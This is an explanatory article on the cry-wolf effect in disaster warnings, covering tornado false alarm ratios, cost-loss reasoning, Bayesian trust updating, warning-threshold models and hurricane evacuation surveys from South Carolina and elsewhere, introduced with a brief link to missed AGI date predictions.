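# The cry-wolf effect: what disaster warning research shows, and what it implies for AGI predictions that miss their date

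## What counts as a false alarm, and what is the cry-wolf effect?

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's trust in warnings, or in their response to them, caused by earlier false alarms. Researchers also call it the false alarm effect. It matters most to agencies that warn of hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and earthquakes, which often have to issue warnings before they know whether the danger will arrive. If each false alarm makes people a little less likely to shelter or evacuate the next time, issuing too many warnings leads to deaths. Social scientists have looked for the effect in surveys, casualty records and laboratory experiments, and their results conflict. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, noted that much of the earlier work on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods found no effect, while several newer analyses of tornadoes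 found one.

People who warn about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, face a version of the same problem. Some have publicly predicted that AGI will, or probably will, exist by a named date. When the date passes without AGI, listeners may discount the next warning. Definitions of AGI differ, which affects whether a forecast counts as wrong. How closely a missed prediction resembles a siren with no tornado depends on what counts as a false alarm, a question tornado forecasters have had to settle to score their warnings.

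### The fable and the book

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy amuses himself by shouting that a wolf is attacking the flock. The villagers run to help and find no wolf. He does it again, and they come again. When a wolf does arrive, nobody responds to his shouts, and he loses the sheep. The traditional moral is that nobody believes a liar, even when he tells the truth.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made the story a research subject with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, which reports laboratory experiments in which he announced threats and then cancelled them. Trainor and colleagues cite the book for the belief, held by many weather safety professionals, that an office that warns too often will make its public complacent. *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*, a page from the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, gives the theory in nearly the same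 words, but adds that forecasters warn on scientific evidence, unlike the boy, who meant to trick the villagers.

Because of that difference, a listener who knows that the forecaster is honest has a reason to forgive a false alarm. But if three in four of the forecaster's warnings are false alarms, they are still a poor guide to whether a tornado is coming, and the listener could reasonably take that into account without losing goodwill toward the forecaster.

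### Four outcomes and three measures

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), local offices of the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, issue a tornado warning when somebody has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one. The warning specifies the area at risk, the time frame, the hazard and the protective action, meaning the precautions people should take. Official advice is to shelter in place at once, except for people in cars or mobile homes, who should go to another shelter.

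Each warning covers a fixed place and time, so the Weather Service can check it afterwards. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether it issued a warning and whether a tornado occurred. The table uses invented numbers for an office that issues 100 warnings.

| | Tornado occurs | No tornado occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 26 | False alarm: 74 |
| **No warning** | Missed event: 14 | All clear: 9,926 |

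The false alarm ratio (FAR) is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings:

FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 74 / 100 = 74%.

The probability of detection (POD) starts from the tornadoes instead, and gives the share of them that had a warning:

POD = hits / (hits + missed events) = 26 / 40 = 65%.

The other 14 tornadoes, 35% of the total, are missed events.

The false alarm *rate* is a different quantity, although the two names differ by a single word and share an abbreviation. It divides the false alarms by all the occasions on which no tornado occurred:

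False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + all clears) = 74 / 10,000 = 0.74%.

The same office, over the same period, therefore has a false alarm ratio of 74% and a false alarm rate below 1%. The rate also depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as one occasion without a tornado. Counting by the hour instead of by the day would greatly increase the number of all clears and lower the rate, with no change in the forecasting. The ratio is more useful to someone deciding whether to go down to the basement. In this example, a warning means about a one in four chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area, and a far smaller chance of one at that person's house.

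Even specialists mix up the terms "false alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio." The Birmingham page has "False Alarm Rate" in its title, but the percentages it reports are ratios. Anyone comparing studies of the cry-wolf effect has to check which measure each paper used.

POD is also ambiguous, because some warnings go out when the tornado is already on the ground. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, sorted every recorded US tornado from 1986 to 2016 by whether the warning came before it, during it or never. In 2016 the shares were 50%, 14% and 36%, so detection was 50% or 64%, depending on whether a late warning counts as a hit. Until October 2007 the Weather Service counted late warnings as hits. Since then it has split each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged the share of segments that were under a warning.

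### How often US tornado warnings are false

Most tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) lists a tornado false alarm ratio (FAR) of 76% for fiscal year 2003, 74% for 2004 and 77% for 2005. Trainor and colleagues (2015) gave 74% for the preceding five years. The most recent official evaluation, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), was commissioned by the Commerce Department's inspector general and uses data up to fiscal year 2022. It gives the current goal as a FAR of 71% or less and reports that the agency met its goal in nine of the twelve years from fiscal 2011. That puts the present figure at roughly seven false warnings in ten, a little better than the three in four of the older studies.

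The goal is so loose because, at any given level of skill, forecasters can reduce false alarms only by requiring more evidence before they warn, which makes them miss more tornadoes. Suppose the office in the table becomes stricter and issues 60 warnings, 20 of them hits, instead of 100. Its FAR falls from 74% to 67%, but its missed tornadoes rise from 14 to 20. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, blamed this trade-off for missing its false alarm target in fiscal 2005. It added that emergency managers and news media had described a higher ratio as "tolerable" if it brought longer lead times and better detection.

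Forecasters seem to have become less tolerant of false alarms after the spring of 2011, when tornadoes devastated Joplin, Missouri, and much of Alabama. Brooks and Correia found an abrupt break in the national record in 2012. Forecasters shortened their warnings and put more weight on avoiding false alarms, and the false alarm ratio fell. But the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance also fell, from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016, while the share that never had a warning rose from 21% to 36%. Bewley and colleagues interpret the later data similarly, as showing fewer warnings, more tornadoes without one, and less time to take cover. The change may have been worthwhile if the cry-wolf effect is strong, but if it is weak, the country accepted more missed tornadoes for very little benefit.

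The Birmingham office presents its own record as evidence that false alarms can be reduced without missing more tornadoes. It issued 522 tornado warnings between October 2007 and March 2011, with a FAR of 83.0%, and 132 between May 2011 and May 2014, with a FAR of 58.3%. Its POD was 70.6% in both periods, and average lead time fell by nine seconds. The office credits research into which rotating storms produce tornadoes, such as those with cloud bases about 700 to 800 metres above the ground. The 31% in the title is slightly off, since the listed figures give a fall of 24.7 percentage points, or about 30%. Luck and the mix of storms may account for part of the gain, because the comparison covers only one office, with 158 tornadoes in the first period and 94 in the second, and leaves out April 2011. It still shows that better science can lower false alarms without a stricter threshold. The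 national figures after 2011 seem mostly to reflect a stricter threshold.

### Close calls

The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touched down inside the warned area while the warning was in force. A tornado one county away does not count, and neither does one that touches down five minutes after the warning expires. If the neighbouring county had no warning, the Weather Service records both a false alarm and a missed event, even though the forecaster correctly saw that the storm was dangerous and was off by a few miles.

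Warnings used to cover whole counties. Since October 2007, forecasters have outlined a smaller area around the storm's likely track. This spares many people an unnecessary warning, but scoring at the edges of the warned area is as strict as before.

In 2007 Lindsey Barnes, Eve Gruntfest and colleagues argued in *False Alarms and Close Calls* that this all-or-nothing scoring misdescribes both the forecasters' skill and the public's experience. Their model adds close calls to the four outcomes, between hits and false alarms, for warned events that happened nearby or almost happened. It counts a warning followed by a tornado in the next county as a partial success, and a warning as fully false only if no such event occurred or nearly occurred. They also doubted the conventional view that false alarms make people less willing to respond.

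The distinction matters for the cry-wolf effect because the two kinds of error may have opposite effects on trust in warnings. Someone who shelters, comes out to blue sky and hears nothing more has a reason to doubt the next warning. If the same person sees on the evening news that a town ten miles away was wrecked, they may well think the warning was justified and trust the next one more. Both events raise the official FAR by the same amount, so a statistical study that relates official FAR to behaviour combines experiences that could push people in different directions. A weak result might come from combining them.

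Close calls are probably common. *Examining Subdaily Tornado Warning Performance and Associated Environmental Characteristics* (2021) found that more than half of the false alarms during tornado events come after the day's last tornado has died out. Many people who receive those false alarms have presumably heard that a tornado recently touched down in their region.

Some people will also remember an official hit as a false alarm, because a tornado is narrow and a warned area is large, so most people inside the area see no tornado. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", the answers varied widely. Researchers therefore distinguish the official false alarm ratio from the *perceived* false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that a person believes were false.

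### The chain that the effect needs

For false alarms to cause deaths, several things have to happen in order. People notice that a warning was false and trust its source less. They then feel less inclined to act on the next warning, and when it comes, they actually do less. As a result, more of them die or are injured.

Nothing interrupts this sequence in the fable, because the villagers run to the field and see that there is no wolf, and all their warnings come from one boy. With real warnings, the sequence can break at many points. The Weather Service does not tell the public which of its warnings failed, or why, and does not actively publicise yearly ratios, so people judge by the weather they see and by television. Those who do notice a false alarm may blame the weather and not the forecaster. Those who lose some trust may go to the basement anyway, because they have children in the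 house or a family plan that they follow out of habit.

The last link, from less sheltering to more deaths, is the hardest to observe. In its reply to Bewley and colleagues, NOAA said that under 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of those kill a single person. Many people who ignore a warning therefore come to no harm, and a real drop in sheltering could take years to show up in the death toll. The link before that is also hard to observe, because Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service calculates its FAR every year but has no data on how the public responds to its messages.

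Researchers have had to study the chain from false alarms to deaths in pieces. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, whose work Trainor and colleagues summarise, related false alarms and missed events to trust in the Weather Service, and that trust to what people said they would do in a future tornado. People may act differently when a real warning comes. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done, and compared the answers with both the county's official false alarm ratio (FAR) and the ratio people perceived. Their data could link false alarms to action, but not to deaths.

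Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, asked whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with a higher FAR. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, and measuring them doesn't rely on people's memories or stated intentions. But the study didn't measure trust or how people responded to warnings, so a link between FAR and casualties does not show that distrust is the cause. Areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that make tornadoes deadlier there, and a statistical analysis can adjust only for differences that somebody has measured. Laboratory experimenters avoid this problem because they decide who receives false alarms, so they can say with some confidence what caused a change in trust or choice. However, their volunteers are not facing a tornado, so the experiments can't measure deaths or injuries.

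## How much should a failed warning lower trust?

Listeners can reasonably discount warnings from an office that is usually wrong, so a drop in response after a run of false alarms does not by itself show that the public overreacted. Researchers would also need to estimate how much a careful listener would change their behaviour after the same experience, which depends on how likely the next warning is to be right and how likely it must be to justify acting.

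### When a warning is worth obeying

Forecasters have a standard answer to the second of these, the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of the protective action, L the loss that the action prevents if the event comes, and p the probability of the event. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing loses L with probability p, which averages out at p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper in the long run whenever

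p > C / L.

If taking protective action costs 1 and an event causes a loss of 20 without it, acting is worthwhile whenever the event's probability is above 5%. If the local office has a FAR of 90%, a household that obeys all of its next 100 warnings spends 100, while one that ignores them suffers ten events and loses 200. Obeying halves the total cost despite ninety false alarms, and it becomes more expensive than ignoring the warnings only when the FAR exceeds 95%.

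L includes only losses that the action can prevent. If a tornado would flatten the house either way, L includes the lives of people who could have sheltered in the basement but not the house. The probability p is the chance of harm to the person deciding, not the chance of a touchdown somewhere in the warned area. The FAR alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to go downstairs.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's villagers. They priced the response at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10 each) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each), a ratio of 0.1. An honest boy should therefore have shouted whenever he thought a wolf was more than 10% likely, and up to nine in ten of his shouts could have been false. The villagers gave up at a false alarm rate of around 67%, which was too impatient at these prices, but only if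 the boy's shouts were some evidence of a wolf. In the fable he was lying, so the villagers had good reason to stay at home.

The rule can favour very high false alarm ratios in real systems too. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated an ideal alert system that knows an earthquake's size and location the moment it starts. Even then, the shaking at any one place typically differs from the prediction by a factor of up to two. For a user whose damage costs 100 times as much as taking cover, alerts cut total costs by 28% if the user acts only when damaging shaking is more likely than not. Acting at a 5% probability cuts costs by 80%, although 79% of the alerts are false. Waiting for a higher probability saves less because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and the few small ones that shake unexpectedly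 hard cause most of the damaging shaking. Minson and colleagues would not give the same advice to a nuclear power plant, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) ran a machine-learning forecast on past seismic records from volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimate that acting on the forecast would have cut losses by about 90%, with 40 false alarms. That figure rests on a single eruption and assumes, as the earthquake calculation does, that people would still have obeyed an alarm after 40 false ones.

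People who fear a ruinous loss more than frequent small costs should accept still more false alarms. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs a tenth as much to guard against as it does in damage. The average monthly loss is lowest when the forecaster warns falsely on 8% of harmless days, but the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest at 23%. Moving from 8% to 23% raises the share of warnings that prove false (the FAR) from about 83% to 90%, and the share of events with a warning from about 47% to 75%.

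### What a listener should learn from a false alarm

The cost-loss rule requires a value for p, which most people have to estimate from experience. They can do this with Bayes' rule, weighting each possibility by how well it predicted what happened.

Take a listener who has just moved to a town and knows nothing about its warning office. The listener thinks it equally likely that the office is a good one, whose warnings verify 25% of the time, or a poor one, whose warnings verify 5% of the time. The first warning is a false alarm. A good office produces a false alarm on 75% of its warnings and a poor one on 95%, so the belief that the office is good becomes

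(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.375 / 0.85 = 44%.

Now suppose the first ten warnings are all false. A good office has a run like that with probability 0.75 to the tenth power, or 5.6%, and a poor one with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or 59.9%. The even starting odds cancel, which leaves

0.056 / (0.056 + 0.599) = about 9%.

The eleventh warning is a hit. A good office hits 25% of the time and a poor one 5%, so

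(0.086 × 0.25) / (0.086 × 0.25 + 0.914 × 0.05) = 0.0215 / 0.0672 = 32%.

The last column of the table gives the chance that the next warning will be right, which the listener needs for the cost-loss rule. It is an average of 25% and 5%, weighted by the listener's current belief.

| Experience so far | Belief that the office is good | Chance that the next warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% |
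| One false alarm | 44% | 14% |
| Ten false alarms | 9% | 7% |
| Ten false alarms, then a hit | 32% | 11% |

A single false alarm should barely lower trust in a warning office, because even a good office gives three for every hit. A hit is much stronger evidence that the office is good, because poor offices rarely have one. Each false alarm multiplies the odds that the office is good by 0.79 and each hit multiplies them by 5, so it takes about seven false alarms to cancel one hit.

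Whether a listener should obey a warning depends on the cost of sheltering and the loss it would prevent, as well as on trust. If sheltering costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, warnings are still worth obeying after ten false alarms, because the 7% chance that the next one is right is above the 5% threshold. They stay worth obeying after any number of false alarms, because even the poor office is right 5% of the time. A neighbour who has seen the same warnings and holds the same beliefs, but whose cost is a tenth of the loss, should stop obeying after the fifth false alarm, when the chance that the next warning is right drops just below 10%, and start again after the hit. A measured fall in trust therefore need not reduce sheltering, and when sheltering does fall, people may have good reason.

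How much trust falls also depends on the starting belief. Somebody who was 95% sure the office was good would still be 64% sure after ten false alarms, and somebody who knew its long-run record for certain would learn nothing from them. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes a similar point. The boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, the villagers find none, and they call him an alarmist. If his number was right, they should have expected to find no wolf nineteen times out of twenty. The same arithmetic applies to somebody who names a date for AGI, though listeners have far fewer outcomes to learn from.

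The example simplifies the listener's task by assuming only two kinds of office and counting each false alarm as a separate piece of evidence. Three false alarms from one storm on one evening are weaker evidence about an office than three from different storms. Close calls also complicate the task. If a good office has more of them than a poor one, a close call should lower trust less than a complete miss does, and could even raise it.

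### Warning less often to keep people listening

If people respond less when warnings are often false, whether or not they should, a forecaster who wants to prevent as much harm as possible has a reason to hold some warnings back. Roulston and Smith worked out how many by adding a compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning, to the cost-loss calculation.

In their simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, the probabilities are accurate, and the compliance rate equals the threshold at which the forecaster warns. If the office warns at 10%, one person in ten acts. If it waits for 90%, nine in ten do. When acting costs next to nothing, the share of the total loss that the warnings prevent, for a threshold t, is

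t × (1 − t²).

The first term is the compliance rate and the second is the share of events that have a warning. A threshold of 10% prevents about 10% of the loss because few people comply, and a threshold of 90% prevents about 17% because most events come without a warning. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38%. With full compliance, the best threshold would be close to zero.

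Roulston and Smith noticed that 58% is close to the 60% probability at which the UK Met Office then issued early warnings of severe weather. That threshold looked far too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule, and they suggested that imperfect compliance might justify it. The match is weak evidence for this explanation, because they chose the link between threshold and compliance for its simplicity, and because high probabilities of severe weather are much rarer than low ones.

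Their fuller version allows for both points. The user can set how rare confident forecasts are, and compliance equals the warning threshold t raised to a power λ, which measures intolerance of false alarms. At λ = 0 everyone obeys every warning. With λ at about 0.2, confident forecasts common, and the cost of acting at a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%. At that threshold 79% of people comply, against 40% if the office warned at 1%, and the total cost is less than half as high.

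The gain nearly vanishes when events are rare and the public is intolerant of false alarms, which is the case that worries disaster agencies. Roulston and Smith estimated that the Met Office's 60% threshold implied a λ above 1, and possibly above 3. At those values, the higher threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts and forecasters are almost never near certain about an extreme event. Withholding warnings may therefore achieve little. Nobody had measured λ, and Roulston and Smith described the link between thresholds and compliance as poorly understood. They preferred that forecasters publish probabilities and let users apply their own thresholds.

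Compliance in this model depends on the office's threshold but not on past warnings, so a town responds the same way after three false alarms as after three hits. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) adds the effect of past warnings. It simulates a thousand years of river floods in a community whose trust in its warnings runs from 0 to 1. Trust rises by 0.1 after each correct warning and falls by 0.1 after each false alarm or missed flood. Preparedness is the average of trust and the community's memory of past floods, which flood damage refreshes and which otherwise fades by half in about 25 years. A warning reduces a flood's damage to a fifth at full preparedness and has no effect at zero preparedness.

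In one simulation, a string of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust. A severe flood in year 452 then did more damage, despite an accurate warning, than in an otherwise similar simulation without trust. Sawada and colleagues call this an implicit cost of false alarms, which leave the community less prepared for later floods. In the version without trust, if obeying warnings is free, the best policy is to warn at the slightest chance of a flood. With trust included, it was best to warn only when the chance was fairly high, even if obeying was free. The threshold for warning mattered more in communities behind high levees, where floods are too rare to keep memories fresh and preparedness depends on trust. It also mattered more when the forecasts were inaccurate.

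These results depend heavily on the equal steps of 0.1. If three warnings in four are false, trust falls three times for every rise and loses 0.05 per warning on average. From 0.77, the starting value in the first simulation, it would reach the bottom after about fifteen warnings, even if the office never missed a flood. The Bayesian listener, given the same warnings, would grow steadily surer that the office was the good one, because each hit offsets nearly seven false alarms. Sawada and colleagues in effect assumed a strong cry-wolf effect, and their simulation shows what would follow from it. They also tried steps of 0.8 for false alarms or for missed floods. The best threshold shifted accordingly, rising when false alarms badly hurt trust, and it shifted further when the forecasts were accurate. They acknowledge that the data do not fully support their trust rule, and the tornado surveys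 they drew on disagree with one another.

Sawada and colleagues found that total losses hardly change as the warning threshold moves near its best level, which may help explain why those surveys disagree. If a national weather service already warns at about the right level, regions with somewhat more or fewer false alarms should suffer similar losses, and a comparison between them could easily miss a real effect. Sawada and colleagues recommend instead tracking how people respond over time to recent hits and false alarms, which is slower and more expensive.

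### Distrust without any false alarms

People can also doubt a warning because they suspect that the authority warns too readily. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models this as a game played once, in which an authority with a sometimes faulty detector decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee cannot see the detector, but knows how accurate it is and what the authority stands to gain or lose. On receiving an order, the evacuee uses Bayes' rule to work out the chance of a real threat, then follows the same cost-loss rule, leaving if that chance exceeds the cost of leaving divided by the harm that leaving would avoid.

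Problems arise when the evacuee and the authority have different thresholds for evacuating, usually because the evacuee minds losing a day's work more than the authority does. The worked example that Rigos and colleagues give for this case is inconsistent with their own formula, since it implies a probability above 1 that the authority orders an evacuation, so the figures here are invented. In this example, a real threat exists on 1% of occasions and the detector is right 90% of the time. The evacuee wants to leave if the chance of a threat is above 2%, while the authority wants people out if it is above 0.05%. The chance of a real threat is 8.3% when the detector signals one and 0.11% when it doesn't. The authority would therefore want an evacuation even when the detector signals no threat, but the evacuee would not.

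If the authority gave orders only after threat readings, the evacuee would always leave, and the authority would be tempted to give orders after quiet readings too. If it gave an order every time, the chance of a threat, given an order, would still be the original 1%, and the evacuee would stay. In equilibrium, the authority gives an order after every threat reading and after about 41% of quiet ones, which makes the chance of a threat, given an order, exactly 2%. The evacuee is then indifferent between leaving and staying, and leaves just often enough that the authority gains nothing by giving more orders, since each one costs it money. The evacuee therefore obeys only some of the orders, and 98% of them are false.

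A more accurate detector solves the problem. If the detector is 99% accurate, the chance of a threat after a quiet reading is 0.01%, too low for the authority to want an evacuation. The authority then orders one only after a threat reading, when the chance of a threat is 50%, so the evacuee always leaves when ordered.

Rigos and colleagues call the partial compliance a cry-wolf effect, but it doesn't come from earlier false alarms. The evacuee in their game has no memory and would hesitate at the first order, because the authority's incentives are common knowledge. A run of accurate warnings, which in the flood simulation would rebuild trust, would have no effect in this game unless the detector or the incentives also changed. Making orders more expensive to issue would restore their credibility, though Rigos and colleagues consider that wasteful. They suggest announcing evacuation drills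 in advance, since an unannounced drill is another order with no threat behind it.

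## Do people stop evacuating after hurricanes that miss?

Hurricanes are a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect outside simulations. Leaving home for a night or two is a much bigger burden than going down to the basement, so impatience with false alarms ought to show, and officials sometimes tell the same towns to evacuate several times in a few years. Officials can't avoid most of these false alarms. According to the National Research Council's *Hurricane Elena, Gulf Coast* (1991), 24-hour forecasts of a hurricane's position in the 1980s were off by about 120 miles on average, while parts of Pinellas County, Florida, needed 20 to 26 hours to evacuate safely. Officials therefore had to decide before anyone knew where the storm would land.

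Many officials expect residents to tire of evacuating for storms that miss. Claims Journal's *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue* (2019) reported this concern as Hurricane Dorian threatened the coast. In Horry County, South Carolina, which includes Myrtle Beach, an emergency manager estimated that between 15% and 40% of residents in the evacuation zones left (Morgan, 2019, *Complacency Isn't the Only Reason People Don't Evacuate for Hurricanes*). Researchers have followed the county since 1996, so that estimate can be compared with their findings.

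### Bertha and Fran

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered coastal evacuations for Hurricane Bertha in July and Hurricane Fran in September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, and South Carolina had mostly wind damage. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter saw this as a natural test of the cry-wolf effect. Less than two weeks after Fran, their team interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head, near the southern end of the state's coast, and 143 in Myrtle Beach, near the northern end. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow described the results to an online meeting of emergency managers.

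Bertha's miss had no obvious effect on the response to Fran. Of those interviewed, 42% left for Bertha in July and 60% left for Fran in September, while 76% made the same choice both times. These figures imply that about 39% left twice, 37% stayed twice, 21% stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, and 3% left for Bertha and stayed for Fran. Only the last group behaved as the cry-wolf theory predicts, and more than nine in ten of the people who left for Bertha left again for Fran.

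Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would leave if another hurricane approached. About a third said yes, 48% said "it depends" and 21% said no. Most who said "it depends" were thinking of the storm's strength, its path and the chance of a direct hit or a flood. Among those who said no, a few blamed false alarms, including one who said "Government leaders cried wolf too often", but the largest group thought their homes were safe. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed home for both storms, so Bertha's miss can't explain why they first stayed. The other 19% make up about 4% of the whole sample, which is roughly the largest share that the two misses could have turned from evacuees into outright refusers, though some who said "it depends" may also have become more reluctant.

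Dow concluded that crying wolf played only a minor role, but worried about an "evacuation-resistant" group. The talk gives inconsistent figures for the group's size, 21% in the survey answers and almost a third in the closing summary.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Fran was larger and stronger than Bertha throughout its approach, with winds of about 115 mph at landfall against Bertha's 105, so we would expect more people to leave for it regardless of any effect from Bertha. If 70% would have left for Fran had Bertha never happened, the 60% who did leave would reflect a substantial cry-wolf effect. The interviewers also found people at the entrances of grocery and discount stores, a quick way to reach residents after a storm, but shoppers may not resemble everyone else. Above all, the South Carolina results had no comparison group of people who went through the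 same two storms without a false alarm.

### A comparison across the state line

Another survey of the same two storms has a comparison group. *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker, 1997) reports telephone interviews with 815 residents in January 1997, about half in the Myrtle Beach area of South Carolina and half in south-eastern North Carolina. Bertha was a false alarm for the South Carolina group but a hit for the North Carolina group. If false alarms discourage people, South Carolinians should have responded worse to Fran, relative to their response to Bertha, than North Carolinians did.

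| | South Carolina (Bertha missed) | North Carolina (Bertha hit) |
|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Left for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |

People didn't stop evacuating. Evacuation rose by 15 points in South Carolina and 13 in North Carolina, and people who had left for Bertha were almost equally likely to leave again in both states (89% in one and 91% in the other, a difference well within sampling error). But the survey included only 126 Bertha evacuees in one state and 162 in the other, so it could easily have missed a real cry-wolf effect of five points, and perhaps one as large as nine.

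What officials told people also differed between the two states. The share who understood that they *must* leave rose from 29% for Bertha to 44% for Fran in South Carolina, but only from 28% to 37% in North Carolina, so clearer orders might have hidden some fatigue. However, there is no sign of fatigue among people who heard a mandatory order. Their evacuation rate rose from 56% to 70% in South Carolina and from 81% to 90% in North Carolina. The results for people who heard only a recommendation fit the cry-wolf theory better. Their rate rose by 4 points in South Carolina and 12 in North Carolina, but the Fran figures come from only about 75 people in one state and 60 in the other.

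A larger problem is that Bertha was more a close call than a pure false alarm for Myrtle Beach, because it struck the next state up the coast. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about the effect of a storm that turns out to sea and harms nobody.

### Six storms in one county

Dow and Cutter interviewed Horry County residents after Hurricane Bonnie in 1998 and sent the same people a questionnaire after Hurricane Floyd in 1999. *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (Dow and Cutter, 2000) reports what the 123 people who replied had done in six storms over a little more than three years.

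| Storm | Date | Highest wind speed (mph) | Left home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

Bertha and Bonnie are the most useful comparison because they reached the same top wind speed. Slightly more people left for Bonnie, even though Bertha and Fran had both missed by then. Floyd then prompted the largest evacuation, and on the whole more people left for stronger storms. The exception was Irene, a weak storm that came only weeks after Floyd. Fewer people left for it than had left for Dennis, which was even weaker. People may have been tired of evacuating after Floyd, when some took more than 15 hours to drive 100 miles. But Dow and Cutter don't report whether officials made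 the same requests for Dennis and Irene, and storms of that strength differ in many other ways.

The panel also shows that people who say "it depends" usually mean it. Of the 47 people who said in 1998 that their next decision would depend on a storm's severity, 85% evacuated for Floyd, so the 48% who gave this answer in 1996 seem much less worrying.

However, Dow and Cutter's panel was unusually willing to evacuate, and 89% of its members had left home for a hurricane at least once since 1996. In a separate telephone survey of the South Carolina coast, 62% of Horry County respondents said they had left for Floyd, compared with 84% of the panel. Residents who had stopped caring about hurricane warnings were presumably less likely to return a questionnaire about them.

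There is also a hint of a cry-wolf effect among the few who stayed for Floyd, though the sample is very small. Four of the 15 Horry County residents who gave a main reason for staying named past experience, compared with 7% of those who stayed along the coast as a whole. Farther south, where people remembered the destruction of Hurricane Hugo in 1989, past experience more often persuaded people to leave.

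Compared with this record, the estimate that 15% to 40% evacuated for Dorian in 2019 doesn't look like a collapse. The panel's 38% for Bertha, at the start of the run of misses, falls inside that range.

### Response held up, but did trust?

Although evacuation held up in 1996, Dow concluded that state and local officials had lost considerable credibility. Only about 6% to 8% of interviewees named the governor's office as the most reliable source of information, against 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. Fewer than 2% of those who answered "it depends" said their decision would depend on an official order. If false alarms reduce officials' credibility without changing what residents do, studies that count only evacuees miss that effect.

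The evidence that false alarms reduced trust in the governor is thin. The study didn't measure trust before Bertha, so it can't show whether they did. Between the two storms, Dow found no dramatic change in which sources people considered reliable, although the media gained somewhat. People who named the Weather Channel as the *most* reliable source didn't necessarily distrust the governor, since governors base their orders on the same forecasts. In 1999, Dow and Cutter asked the Horry County panel whether each source had overstated or understated the danger. They found that 27% thought the governor had overstated it, and 27% thought the Weather Channel had. Many more people had no opinion of the governor than of the Weather Channel. Residents had found a source they could watch all day, which could explain most of what Dow saw.

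Officials still influenced people's decisions to leave. In Baker's survey, 48% of those who left their South Carolina homes because of Fran gave advice or orders from elected officials as a reason. That share may be somewhat inflated, because people who left may be more likely to remember hearing an order.

Even so, steady evacuation rates don't prove that people still trusted the officials who issued the warnings. Coastal residents could doubt the governor and leave anyway, because they could watch the storm approach on television. The rates also give little reassurance about warnings of dangers that the public can't check for itself.

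### What the reviews add

Before the 1996 storms, most experts already thought the cry-wolf worry was exaggerated. The National Research Council called it "usually overrated" for hurricanes. Its main example was Panama City, Florida, which had three evacuations in 1985. Hurricane Elena caused two of them within a few days, when it approached, drifted east, then turned back and landed in Mississippi. Hurricane Kate caused the third in November. Telephone surveys found that response did not fall from one evacuation to the next. But the second order for Elena was more urgent than the first, and the storm's winds had risen from 100 to 125 mph, so here too a stronger threat could have offset some fatigue.

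The Council also cited surveys in which 80% to 90% of people who had evacuated for a false alarm said they would do the same again. But it warned in the same chapter that answers to hypothetical questions are extremely poor predictors of what people do in a real hurricane. The behaviour in Panama City is therefore better evidence than these survey answers.

In an influential 1991 review of 15 studies of 12 hurricanes, Baker concluded that the effect of past hurricane experience varied greatly from study to study. Huang (2014), in *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, pooled the studies published since then and looked separately at "unnecessary" evacuation, meaning evacuation from a place that the hurricane then missed. Across the five studies that measured it, with 2,055 respondents in total, the average correlation between evacuating unnecessarily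 and leaving the next time was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.04. The average correlation between receiving an official warning and leaving was 0.36.

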